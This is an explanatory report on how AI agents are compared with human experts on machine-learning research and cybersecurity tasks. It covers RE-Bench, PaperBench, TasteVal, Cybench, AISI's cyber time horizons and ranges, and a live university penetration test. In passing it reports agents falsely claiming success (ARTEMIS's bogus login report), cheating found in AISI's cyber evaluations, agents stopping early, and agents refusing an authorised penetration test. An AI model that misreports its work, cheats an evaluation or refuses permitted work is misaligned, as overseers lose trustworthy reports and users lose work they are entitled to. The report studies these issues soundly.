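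Studies measure researchers' hours differently. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) includes hours when an experiment ran overnight unattended in its researchers' times, whereas METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) counts only active human time. Someone who works for four hours and then leaves an experiment running for twelve has used 16 hours by *PaperBench*'s measure and four by METR's.

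METR (2026) describes two ways to reduce such results to one number. Evaluators can let agents spend until their scores stop rising, then compare the scores. Or they can fix a target score and compare what each agent spends to reach it. The first method fails if scores never level off, and the second gives no answer for an agent that never reaches the target.

### RE-Bench: agents start fast and people catch up

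METR's RE-Bench (2024) was an early attempt to compare agents and human experts over a range of budgets. The experts made eight-hour attempts at its seven open-ended tasks in machine learning research engineering. On most tasks, agents can run a program that scores their current solution exactly, so they can make a change, see whether the score improves and try again.

Agents from 2024 did better than people on small budgets, but people overtook them on larger ones. METR plotted the results against computing time, elapsed time and cost. Its cost figures left out the computing used for experiments, which favours whichever side runs more experiments.

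In *Expenditure on Agents*, METR's Tom Cunningham (2026) offers an explanation for the change of lead. He writes that agents can broadly either do a task more cheaply than people or not do it at all. An agent quickly finds the improvements it can make, and further spending then achieves little. Cunningham and his colleagues compare this to an apple picker who can reach only the low branches, and so fills one basket quickly but cannot fill a second.

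Later models, including Claude Opus 4.6, have done much better on RE-Bench. Developers now often report whether a model passes a threshold based on the average time people take to reach a certain score. This is less informative than the original curves, because a model that beats the typical eight-hour result might be slightly or far ahead of people, and people might still overtake it if both had sixteen hours.

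### PaperBench: 48 hours of work by doctoral researchers

PaperBench sets the longer task of reproducing a published machine learning paper's results without seeing its authors' code. Starace and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, chose 20 papers from a leading 2024 conference. They worked with an author of each paper to divide the task into small pass-or-fail requirements, 8,316 in all. A submission's score is the share of requirements it meets, weighted by importance. An AI model grades the submissions because an expert would need tens of hours per paper.

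PaperBench's human baseline comes from eight people who had or were studying for a doctorate in machine learning. Three people, working part-time, independently tried to replicate each of four papers. After a week, only the best of the three continued, for up to three more weeks. On the three papers with 48 hours of recorded effort, these best attempts had an average replication score of 41.4%, compared with 26.6% for OpenAI's o1.

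o1 was ahead at first, but its score mostly levelled off after an hour, and people overtook it after 24 hours. People spent the early hours reading the paper while o1 was already writing code.

The conditions favoured people. Their score was the best of three attempts, while o1's was an average. They could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT, and four of the twelve human attempts ran on a faster chip than the agents had.

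However, people cost far more. At $150 an hour, 48 hours of work would cost $7,200, or less if some of those hours were unattended. A 12-hour run of o1 cost about $400, so the same money would pay for 18 runs. Extra runs would help only if someone could pick the best one, which is difficult here because neither people nor agents see the grading requirements.

Agents can also fail to use their full budget. Most of the models often stopped early, reporting either that they had finished or that they had hit a problem they could not solve. When Starace and colleagues removed the option to stop and rewrote the prompts, o1's score on all 20 papers rose from 13.2% to 24.4%. The same changes lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 21.0% to 16.1%, which reversed the ranking of the two models.

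### What would the same money buy from people?

Cunningham and colleagues at METR (July 2026) proposed comparing agents and people by cost. Their "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an agent and human researchers would make the same progress. If agents have the early lead seen on RE-Bench, they make more progress than people on budgets below the horizon and less on budgets above it.

One test used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. An agent that enters now therefore starts with a program from which people have already removed most of the obvious inefficiencies.

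Nobody had timed the contestants, so METR estimated how long their work took. Two leading contributors recalled spending 142 hours on six records that made training 9.8% faster in total, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had an AI model estimate the effort behind every record from its code and discussion, but these estimates missed much of the work that wasn't recorded there. For one record, the model estimated about seven hours, while the contributor remembered 40 hours of reading and experiments. METR scaled up the model's estimates to match the contributors' and arrived at about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

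METR then had six models try to improve on a record from March 2026, spending up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no speed-up that held up when METR reran their solutions. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a genuine speed-up of about 1.5%. METR estimates that $10,000 of human work would have produced a 4% speed-up. Opus 4.8's expenditure horizon was $3,300, so by METR's estimate it was better value than people for small budgets but worse for large ones.

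These horizons depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speed-up | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Raising the assumed cost of human progress tenfold lengthens Opus 4.8's horizon 120-fold. The lowest assumed cost also puts GPT-5.5 ahead of Opus 4.8. METR suspects that $2,500 is too low, and one interview supports this. A contributor with 18 records estimated that he spent another 500 hours in a year thinking and talking about ideas. That averages 28 hours per record, more than the average of 24 hours of direct work that the two contributors reported. Counting this time would roughly double the cost of human progress and lengthen the agents' horizons.

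Experiments made up about 70% to 90% of the agents' costs, because METR gave them constant access to 32 chips. By comparison, each contributor had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing across all their records. METR thinks a cheaper set-up would not have changed the horizons much, because the agents' progress had flattened out. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the two best models' changes but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

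*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) cites this study as evidence that agents "approach the cost-effectiveness of expert researchers". That is a generous reading, because METR estimated that people had put about $250,000 worth of work into the contest and concluded that agents working alone had so far made minimal difference to its progress.

### TasteVal: separating judgement from coding

Oliver Jaffe and Dane Sherburn, who had both worked on PaperBench, published TasteVal in October 2026 to measure research judgement without also measuring programming. Researchers often call this judgement "taste". It means knowing which problems are worth solving, which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. TasteVal sets the problem and tests the other two abilities.

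The person or model under test described an experiment in words, and a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code, ran it and reported the results. The coding agent was not told whether its instructions came from a person or a model. An AI monitor sent back descriptions that were too vague to carry out or that specified details of the code. A second monitor checked that the coding agent's reports contained no research advice.

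Each attempt was limited to 40 hours on one H100 chip and 120 hours of elapsed time. Only time when the chip was busy counted toward the 40 hours, so thinking between experiments didn't reduce them.

Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks secret, but they published a similar one. In it, the researcher chooses training text for a small language model from a pool of unfiltered web pages in nine languages. The pool has about 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model will train on 500 million. The pool contains almost 1.5 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu, and the languages count equally in the final score. The researcher must decide how to filter out spam, what share of the training text to give each language and how often to repeat the scarce Zulu text, and a good guess can save hours of experiments.

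Twenty-four experts took part, with at least two on each task. They had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and their research experience matched their tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn paid each expert to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field beforehand. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The models were judged against the best human attempt on each task.

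### How the compute multiplier works

TasteVal's main measure is the compute multiplier, which compares how much compute the expert and the model need to reach the same score. Two attempts rarely end with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare the compute each needed to reach the lower of the two final scores.

Suppose a deliberately weak solution scores 0 and the expert's final solution, after 40 hours of computing, scores 1. A model passes 1 after 20 hours and finishes at 1.5. The multiplier compares the computing time each needed to reach the lower final score, which here is the expert's. It is 40/20, or 2, meaning the model needed half as much computing.

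Now suppose the model finishes at only 0.6, a score the expert had passed after 10 hours. The multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25.

In the first case, the model's extra half point has no effect on the multiplier. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore report the final score separately. They compare the newest models with Claude Opus 5.0 and then convert the result to the human scale, assuming that the ratio between Opus 5.0 and the experts is the same at every score. Each model attempted each task six times, and its overall multiplier is a geometric mean.

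| Model | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score (best expert = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15 to 4.37) | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75 to 3.70) | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77 to 3.02) | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69 to 2.33) | 1.11 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45 to 1.78) | 1.01 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06 to 0.21) | 0.53 |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03 to 0.14) | 0.22 |

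A multiplier of 2.3 means that Claude Opus 5.5 would typically match the best expert's final score after about 17 of the 40 hours. It is the only model in this table whose whole interval is above 1. It refused one of the eight tasks, but excluding that task barely changed the result.

Its final score was only 14% higher than the best expert's. This is compatible with its compute multiplier because progress slows late in an attempt, when a small gain in score can take many hours of computing. The apparent rate of progress also depends on which measure is used. The compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The final score has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no clear acceleration.

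### Has the crossover disappeared?

Claude Opus 5.5 was also much cheaper than the experts. An average run cost $282, including computing and the coding agent, while an expert's attempt cost $9,123 on the same basis, about 32 times as much. Most of the difference was salary. The median expert worked for 67 hours, or almost $8,000 at the $119 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assumed.

On RE-Bench and PaperBench, people overtook the agents when given more time. Jaffe and Sherburn looked for the same pattern by recalculating the results as if every attempt had ended early. For all cut-offs of 10 hours of computing or more, Opus 5.5's multiplier stayed between 2.0 and 2.4. They saw no clear sign that experts would have overtaken it with more than 40 hours. On the four tasks where they plotted scores against cost, Opus 5.5 scored higher than people at lower cost throughout, so it had no expenditure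 horizon.

Newer models are part of the explanation, since older ones often fell back on adjusting numerical settings once they had a working solution. Only 21% of GPT-5's runs improved after 30 hours of computing, compared with 43% of Claude Fable 5.1's.

The choice of task probably matters too. Claude Opus 4.8 was tested in both METR's study and TasteVal. On TasteVal, it matched the best expert's final score at a small fraction of the cost. In the NanoGPT contest, it achieved less than half of what METR thought people could do for the same money. TasteVal's tasks were new, so plenty of easy improvements remained, whereas contestants had already been improving NanoGPT for almost two years. Improving a training program that a company's staff have refined for years is more like the NanoGPT contest.

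### How much depends on the 24 experts?

The human standard for each task was the best of about three attempts, since 24 experts were divided among eight tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn calculated their 95% interval by repeatedly resampling the tasks and the model's runs, but they kept the human attempts fixed. This matters less than it might seem because each task had its own experts, so a weak group would show up as a difference between tasks, which the interval does reflect. But the interval doesn't show how the result would have changed with more experts per task or better ones.

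Opus 5.5's multiplier of 2.3 is measured against the best of three experts per task, and it would change with the number of experts. The following rough estimates assume that experts vary in how much computing they need as much as METR's baseliners varied in time, with a standard deviation of 0.78 in natural logarithms. Against the best of ten experts per task, the multiplier would fall to about 1.3, and against the best of about 22, the lead would disappear. Against a typical expert, the multiplier would be about 4.5.

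The result depends heavily on the assumed spread. With a standard deviation of 0.45, like that of Jørgensen's Norwegian professionals, ten experts per task would lower the multiplier only to about 1.7, and eliminating the model's lead would take well over a hundred. Nobody has measured how much machine learning researchers differ in their use of computing, and three attempts per task are too few to estimate this variation well. TasteVal is good evidence that Opus 5.5 uses computing more efficiently than a typical expert on these tasks, but much weaker evidence that the model is better than the best people in the field.

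The experts also had to instruct a coding agent in an unfamiliar way. In the winning human attempts, the monitor rejected an average of 5.6 descriptions per attempt, compared with 0.5 for Opus 5.5. Three quarters of the rejected human descriptions were too vague. Across all the experts, the rejection rate was 69% lower in the last ten hours of computing than in the first ten, so they were apparently still learning how to instruct the agent. Rejected descriptions used no computing time, but rewriting them took paid working time, so the rejections distort the cost comparison more than they distort the compute multiplier.

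Separating research from coding could also have held back the models or the experts. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this for models by having Claude Opus 4.8 do both jobs itself. Its multiplier was 0.80, almost the same as the 0.84 it achieved through the coding agent. They report no similar test with people. An expert who normally learns by reading code and inspecting a half-finished run might have done better without an intermediary.

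### What did the experts do differently?

The strongest experts first measured how much results varied when they repeated the same experiment, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, and it often combined several training runs in one, whereas people usually changed one thing at a time. METR's agents had a similar weakness in the NanoGPT contest, where some of their apparent speed-ups were noise.

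Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI model check 540 of the models' final submissions for original ideas. None contained a component that was new to the research literature, and none of the experts' submissions did either. In both groups, the better work mostly combined or adapted known methods. The benchmark therefore can't show whether people are still better at inventing new methods, perhaps because 40 hours on one chip gives little opportunity to do so.

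The agents and the experts both had a clear score to aim at, which researchers often lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule and the examples used to check progress on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The experts never tried the harder version, so their results might have fallen too.

TasteVal does not test how well agents choose which problem to work on, and the evidence on that skill is less favourable to AI. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for another researcher. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models also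 designed evaluations for METR staff, who found none of them useful. Both results rest on researchers' opinions of proposed work, whereas TasteVal scores the outcomes of experiments that someone ran.

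## How are security professionals timed and tested against agents?

A security test usually has a clearer end than a research problem, because the attacker either breaks into the target or fails. Hackers have also competed in capture-the-flag contests for decades, which gives evaluators a free source of human results. The scoreboards show when each team solved each puzzle, and early comparisons between agents and people relied heavily on them. More recently, researchers have paid professionals to attempt the same tasks as agents and, in one study, to attack the same live network.

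### First-solve time

In a capture-the-flag (CTF) task, the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed system and submits the hidden string, or flag, as proof. Cybench, a widely used benchmark, consists of 40 CTF tasks from four professional-level contests, according to AI 2027's *Security Forecast*. Its human time for each task is the first-solve time, which is how long it took for any team in the original contest to submit the flag. These times range from two minutes to 25 hours, according to *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025).

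A first-solve time is the fastest team's time, so it gets shorter as more teams enter. If 100 teams entered and their times varied as much as those of METR's baseliners, the first-solve time would be about a seventh of a typical team's time. An agent can therefore look several times weaker on Cybench than on METR's tasks without being any worse at security.

Scoreboards also record elapsed time, whereas a baseline should measure hours of work. If a five-person team submits a flag two hours after a contest opens, the scoreboard shows two hours. The task took ten hours of work if all five worked on it throughout, but only 20 minutes if one member solved it alone after spending the first 100 minutes on other puzzles.

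*Security Forecast* deals with this by defining its "hacking horizon" in terms of a top professional team of five. The horizon is the length of task, measured by the time such a team would need, at which an AI succeeds half the time. This makes the reference population clear, but few scoreboards show how many members of a team worked on a given puzzle.

Cybench is also close to saturation. GPT-5 solved 46% of its tasks in a 2025 test. Peters noted in a later update that by November of that year, Anthropic was reporting about 82% for Claude Opus 4.5 on a subset of the tasks.

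### When AI teams enter the contest

In *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025), Artem Petrov and Dmitrii Volkov compared agents with people in two live contests that they opened to AI teams. The best AI entries finished in the top 5% of about 400 teams in one contest and in the top 10% of about 8,000 in the other. Petrov and Volkov also applied METR's method to the results and found that agents could reliably solve challenges that took the median human participant up to an hour.

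Both the human and AI teams in these contests chose to enter. Anyone could register, including students and people who tried one puzzle and left, while the developers of the AI teams were competing for prize money and presumably expected to do well. If half of the 8,000 teams barely took part, an entry in 800th place would be in the top 10% of registered teams but only the top 20% of those that competed. The scoreboard also ranks teams, which can have one member or many, so a high rank doesn't show how an agent compares with one professional.

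Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) argue in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* that contests also miss the most important risk agents add, which is the speed and efficiency an attacker gains by running many of them at once. A ranking by puzzles solved does not measure that gain.

### The AI Security Institute's cyber time horizon

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has built a set of security tasks, which it describes in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). In each task, the solver has to find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours. AISI has timed experts on over a third of the tasks and uses expert estimates for the rest. It then calculates a time horizon much as METR does, but it reports the 80% horizon and stops each attempt after 2.5 million tokens.

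Under these conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. If METR's usual ratio between 80% and 50% horizons held for security tasks, the model's 50% horizon would be about 60 to 90 minutes. Comparing the 16 minutes with METR's better-known 50% figures would therefore understate the model's horizon by a factor of four to six.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that cyber horizons were doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Horizons would grow 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second. Leaving out any one model changed the revised estimate only slightly, to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. By May, two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above both trends. AISI did not estimate a new doubling time because it could not tell whether the two models were an exception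 or the start of a faster trend.

Only six tasks take experts eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI lifted the token limit. AISI could therefore hardly put an upper limit on either model's time horizon. The human times are also least reliable for these six tasks, because AISI has only a few measured times for them.

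Without the token limit, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. The limit keeps old and new models comparable, but the results understate what an attacker with more money could do. On its simulated networks, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens, 40 times as many. According to summaries of its work, AISI has since reported that raising such limits changes how fast the best models appear to improve. In July 2026, it also reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

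Horizons also leave out the agents' speed. Digital Today reports that GPT-5.5 solved one of AISI's reverse-engineering tasks in 10 minutes 22 seconds, while AISI thought a human expert could spend about 12 hours on it, or about 70 times as long.

### Two studies by Peters and Lyptus Research

Sean Peters, a software engineer, applied METR's method to security in mid-2025 as a self-funded hobby project. Peters used 552 tasks from five benchmarks, ranging from one-second commands to day-long CTF puzzles. Only the 40 Cybench tasks had recorded human times. Peters timed a few of the shortest tasks by hand and estimated the rest, 312 of them with an AI model's help. Peters used Cybench's first-solve times as reference points for the harder puzzles, so the speed of the best contest teams also influenced those estimates.

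The best models had a 50% horizon of six minutes, about a tenth of what METR had found for software tasks, and the horizon was doubling every five months. Peters suspects that fast contest teams account for much of the tenfold gap. At about the same time, Petrov and Volkov compared agents with the median participant and found a horizon of an hour, which supports this explanation. But Peters also gave each model only one attempt per task and at most 25 actions on a CTF puzzle, which would have lowered the scores.

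Peters's work led to the founding of Lyptus Research, a non-profit that repeated the study with ten security professionals, as Peters explains in *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*. The new study covered 291 tasks. According to 4o4-ai's *Import AI 452*, Lyptus took its human times from records of completed tasks and from estimates that the professionals helped calibrate. Lyptus found that horizons had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024.

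| Study | Source of human times | Limit per attempt | Reported horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Timed experts for over a third of tasks, expert estimates for the rest | 2.5 million tokens | 16 minutes at 80% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 8 months, later revised to 4.7 |
| Peters | First-solve times for 40 tasks, estimates for nearly all the rest | 15 or 25 actions on CTF tasks | 6 minutes at 50% (best models of mid-2025) | 5 months |
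| Lyptus | Completed tasks and estimates, with ten professionals | 2 million tokens | 3.2 hours at 50% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 5.7 months since 2024 |

An increase from six minutes to 3.2 hours is five doublings, but the models in the two studies came out less than a year apart, enough time for about two doublings at Lyptus's rate. The other three, a factor of eight, probably come mostly from the change in method, although the newest models were also ahead of Lyptus's trend. The two studies' results therefore cannot be treated as a single trend. Both studies found a doubling time of five to six months, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from unrelated groups because they share a researcher and an approach. AISI's estimate of 4.7 months is better independent support.

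An agent's token budget affects its measured time horizon almost as much as the choice of people does. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when Lyptus raised its token budget from two million to ten million. That increase is 1.8 doublings, or about ten months of progress at the rate Lyptus measured.

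All these horizons use skilled people as the reference population. Researchers at the RAND Corporation tested much less skilled people, who had help from AI chatbots dating from August 2025. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that both novices and more technical users almost never solved the harder CTF tasks in eight hours. In 2026, agents based on two Claude models solved every task in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total, with a person doing little more than restarting stuck programs. One flaw in the comparison, which evaluators can easily repeat, is that one of the models used progress a different model had already made on the same target, so its measured time and cost leave out part of the work.

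### Ten professionals and an agent on a live network

CTF tasks and AISI's exercises all contain a flaw that somebody put there or selected. Professional penetration testers, whom organisations pay to attack their networks and report the weaknesses, have no guarantee that there is a flaw to find. They have to decide where to look among thousands of machines, most of which have nothing wrong with them. A large research university let Lin and colleagues compare people and agents on this kind of work in its computer science networks, which had about 8,000 hosts (computers and other connected devices) in daily use.

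Lin and colleagues recruited ten professionals through referrals and security communities, and paid each a flat $2,000. The professionals had four days of access and were asked to work for at least ten hours. Each received a student-level account and a virtual machine, and the agents used the same kind of machine. The researchers tested six existing agents and two versions of ARTEMIS, an agent they had built. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model assigns work to other models, up to eight at a time in these runs, and a separate step checks findings before submission. One version used GPT-5 throughout. The other combined several models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with Claude Sonnet 4 doing most of the detailed work.

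#### How the scoring worked

Participants earned points for each finding based on how hard it was to detect, how hard it was to exploit and how much damage it could do. Severity was worth 8 points for a critical weakness, 5 for high, 3 for medium, 2 for low and 1 for an informational finding. Participants received full exploitation points if they exploited the weakness, and 80% of them if they only confirmed that it existed.

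For example, a high-severity weakness might carry 4 points for detection and 5 for exploitation (invented values). Exploiting it earns 4 + 5 + 5 = 14 points. Confirming it without exploiting it earns 4 − 1 + 5 = 8. Lin and colleagues chose this rule to reward technical skill. They acknowledge that it departs from normal practice, in which testers favour weaknesses that are easy to exploit.

| Place | Participant | Findings reported | Share valid | Total score |
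|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Professional 1 | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, several models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| 3 | Professional 2 | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| 4 | Professional 4 | 13 | 100% | 85.8 |
| 5 | Professional 5 | 7 | 100% | 68.4 |
| 6 | Professional 3 | 7 | 100% | 65.0 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| 8 | Professional 8 | 4 | 100% | 53.0 |
| 9 | Professional 9 | 6 | 83% | 48.0 |
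| 10 | Professional 10 | 6 | 100% | 39.0 |
| 11 | Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| 12 | Professional 6 | 4 | 75% | 26.4 |
| 13 | Professional 7 | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |
| 14 | CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 57% | 23.6 |
| 15 | CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

The other three agents found nothing. Two refused the task, and one stalled at an early stage.

The stronger version of ARTEMIS placed second, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Its rank doesn't depend much on the unusual scoring. It would still be second, behind Professional 4, on severity points alone, and third on either technical difficulty or the number of valid findings alone. But it led Professional 2 by only 5.2 points, less than the severity points for one critical weakness, so one more finding by Professional 2 could have reversed their order. The lead of the winner, Professional 1, is also open to question, because they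 had done a good deal of research on the network from outside before the timed work began.

#### False reports

Two of the professionals' 71 reports were invalid, compared with seven of the 22 from the two versions of ARTEMIS. Almost half of the GPT-5 version's reports were invalid. ARTEMIS once reported that it had logged in to a system when it had only been sent back to the login page. The scoring formula does not penalize false reports, although someone at the university has to investigate each one.

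The agents also missed a serious weakness that eight of the ten professionals found. It required working with a graphical interface, which ARTEMIS handled badly. The professionals gave up on an old server whose pages modern browsers refused to load, but both versions of ARTEMIS, which worked through text commands, found its weakness. Lin and colleagues later gave ARTEMIS hints about four weaknesses it had missed, and it found each of them at least once. They concluded that ARTEMIS had more trouble noticing weaknesses than exploiting them.

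#### Cost and the time limit

In their abstract, Lin and colleagues compare ARTEMIS at $18 an hour with professional testers at $60. The $18 version came seventh, while the version that came second cost $59 an hour, almost the same as the professionals' assumed wage. Over ten hours, the second-placed version cost about $66 per valid finding, compared with about $87 for the average professional and $46 for the winner.

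Those figures leave out the cost of supervision. A member of the research team watched the agents at all times and could stop them. If a company paid someone $60 an hour to do this, the second-placed version would cost about $132 per valid finding and lose its advantage over the average professional. However, $60 an hour is a salary, and the study paid its professionals up to $200 an hour.

The ten-hour limit probably affected people and agents differently. Real penetration tests usually last one or two weeks, and the professionals kept submitting findings throughout their allotted time. Most of the existing agents stopped early, one of them after less than 20 minutes. ARTEMIS could work for longer, and Lin and colleagues ran it for 16 hours but counted only the first ten. The study can't show whether the professionals or the agents would have been ahead after two weeks.

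The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. Lin and colleagues also acknowledge that ten people are too few for meaningful statistical tests.

The most useful result may be the difference between agents built on the same model. On a large network, GPT-5 came seventh in ARTEMIS, level with the middle of the group of ten professionals, eleventh in Codex, and last in CyAgent, below all ten. The choice of agent made little difference on Cybench's short puzzles, where GPT-5 solved 48.6% of tasks with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with CyAgent, a gap that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. A human comparison therefore applies to a particular agent, and a poor result may be weak evidence of what the model could do in a better one. All the models in the study date from 2025, so the ranking is also a poor guide to current agents.

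### Reverse engineering and the one-point margin

Small samples also make it hard to show that an agent is as good as people. When an ordinary statistical test finds no difference between the two groups, they may be alike, or the sample may be too small to show a difference. *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) used a non-inferiority test, which avoids this problem by checking whether the data rule out the agent being worse than people by more than a margin the researchers choose.

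Doria and colleagues compared people with AI models at reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. An earlier study had 48 people analyse two small programs, RPC and Secrets, and scored their written explanations on seven points. Doria and colleagues gave the same programs to nine AI models, with similar tools, and ran each model five times. An AI model graded the explanations, and in a sample of 200 its marks matched the consensus of three human graders 94.5% of the time.

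The human reference was the top ten of the 48 people on each program. The researchers chose a margin of one point, because even strong analysts sometimes missed one item. They then calculated

D = agents' average score − humans' average score

and asked whether they could rule out a D of −1 or lower. To do so, they needed the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for D to be above −1. These were the results for their "frontier" group, which consisted of GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro:

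| | RPC | Secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' average score | 5.20 | 5.07 |
| Top humans' average score | 6.70 | 5.50 |
| Difference (D) | −1.50 | −0.43 |
| Lower confidence limit for D | −2.21 | −0.92 |
| Non-inferior within one point? | Not established | Yes |

On Secrets, the group's average is unlikely to be more than one point below that of the top humans. This does not show that the two are equal, since a deficit of 0.9 points would fit the data. On RPC, the group failed the non-inferiority test, so a deficit of more than one point remains possible but is not proven.

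Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, pulled down the group's average on RPC. It scored 2.2, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 6.6 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 6.8. Without Gemini, the group would have averaged 6.7, the same as the top humans. Tested individually, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 both passed on both programs, and so did Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose trained parameters anyone can download. These results held after a correction for the chance that some of the 18 tests would pass by luck. The individual results are more informative than the group's because a reverse-engineering job would be assigned to a specific model, not to the average of three.

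#### How demanding was the standard?

One point is a meaningful margin on a seven-point scale. The 28 people in the middle of the human group averaged 4.2 on RPC and 3.3 on Secrets, 2.2 to 2.5 points below the top ten. A model could therefore score more than a third of the way down from the top group to the middle one and still count as non-inferior. With a half-point margin, the frontier group would have failed on Secrets as well.

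Choosing the top ten affects the reference in two opposite ways. Doria and colleagues ranked people by score divided by time, so someone who understood everything but worked slowly could be excluded in favour of someone faster with a lower score. This makes the reference less demanding on understanding alone. But they selected and scored people on the same attempts, so the top ten probably include some who did better than they usually would, which makes the reference more demanding.

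The three successful models averaged about 11 minutes per program, while the top humans averaged 75 minutes on RPC and 47 on Secrets. A more serious concern is that both programs and their source code were public before some of the models were trained, so Doria and colleagues could not rule out that the training data included them.

The programs were also small enough for a model to read nearly all the code and keep it in memory. When the top humans viewed a function (a named section of the program) on RPC, they had already seen it 86% of the time, compared with 8% for the strong models. In a sample of 4,000 real programs, the full code was too large for a memory of one million tokens in 2% to 39% of cases, depending on the type of program. Matching people on two small programs is therefore weak evidence that models would match them on large ones.

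As with ARTEMIS, the result depended on how the model received its information. Gemma 4, which is small enough to run on a single graphics chip, scored 3.2 on RPC when it had to request code piece by piece. When it received a readable version of the whole program at once, it scored 6.8 and passed the test against the top humans.

### The institute's hardest simulated network

AISI also tests agents on cyber ranges, simulated company networks in which an agent has to complete a long attack from start to finish. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step range. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, according to AISI, and a later version succeeded in six of ten. AISI then built harder ranges. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the result for Zero Energy, the hardest so far. This range has stronger security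 controls than The Last Ones, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in.

GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 of its runs, without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs and that an unrelated technical fault stopped its twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the public versions might not do the same. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

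Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, uses the time of the fastest of 12 runs, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run cost $168. Quoting the fastest run overstates the model's typical speed, just as first-solve times overstate the typical speed of human contestants.

AISI's announcement compares the Astra models with GPT-5.6 Sol, not with security professionals. The comparison is good evidence of rapid progress, and it is enough for a safety threshold like OpenAI's, which does not mention human experts. But it does not show whether a skilled team could have compromised the same network, or how long that would have taken.

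An expert would find it harder to estimate how long Zero Energy would take a person than how long The Last Ones would. For The Last Ones, an expert can estimate the time for each of the 32 steps and add them up. Zero Energy came with no such list because nobody planted a route. An expert could estimate how long it would take to follow the routes that models have since found, but that would leave out the time spent searching for a route, which may be most of the work.

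For a measured comparison, professionals would have to attack the same range with the same accidental head start and the same lack of defenders, and have more time than the ten hours allowed in the ARTEMIS study. At $60 an hour, a five-person team working full-time for two weeks would cost $24,000, about 140 times as much as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run, and would produce only one human result to compare with the model's 12.

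## Can contest rankings and hiring tests serve as baselines?

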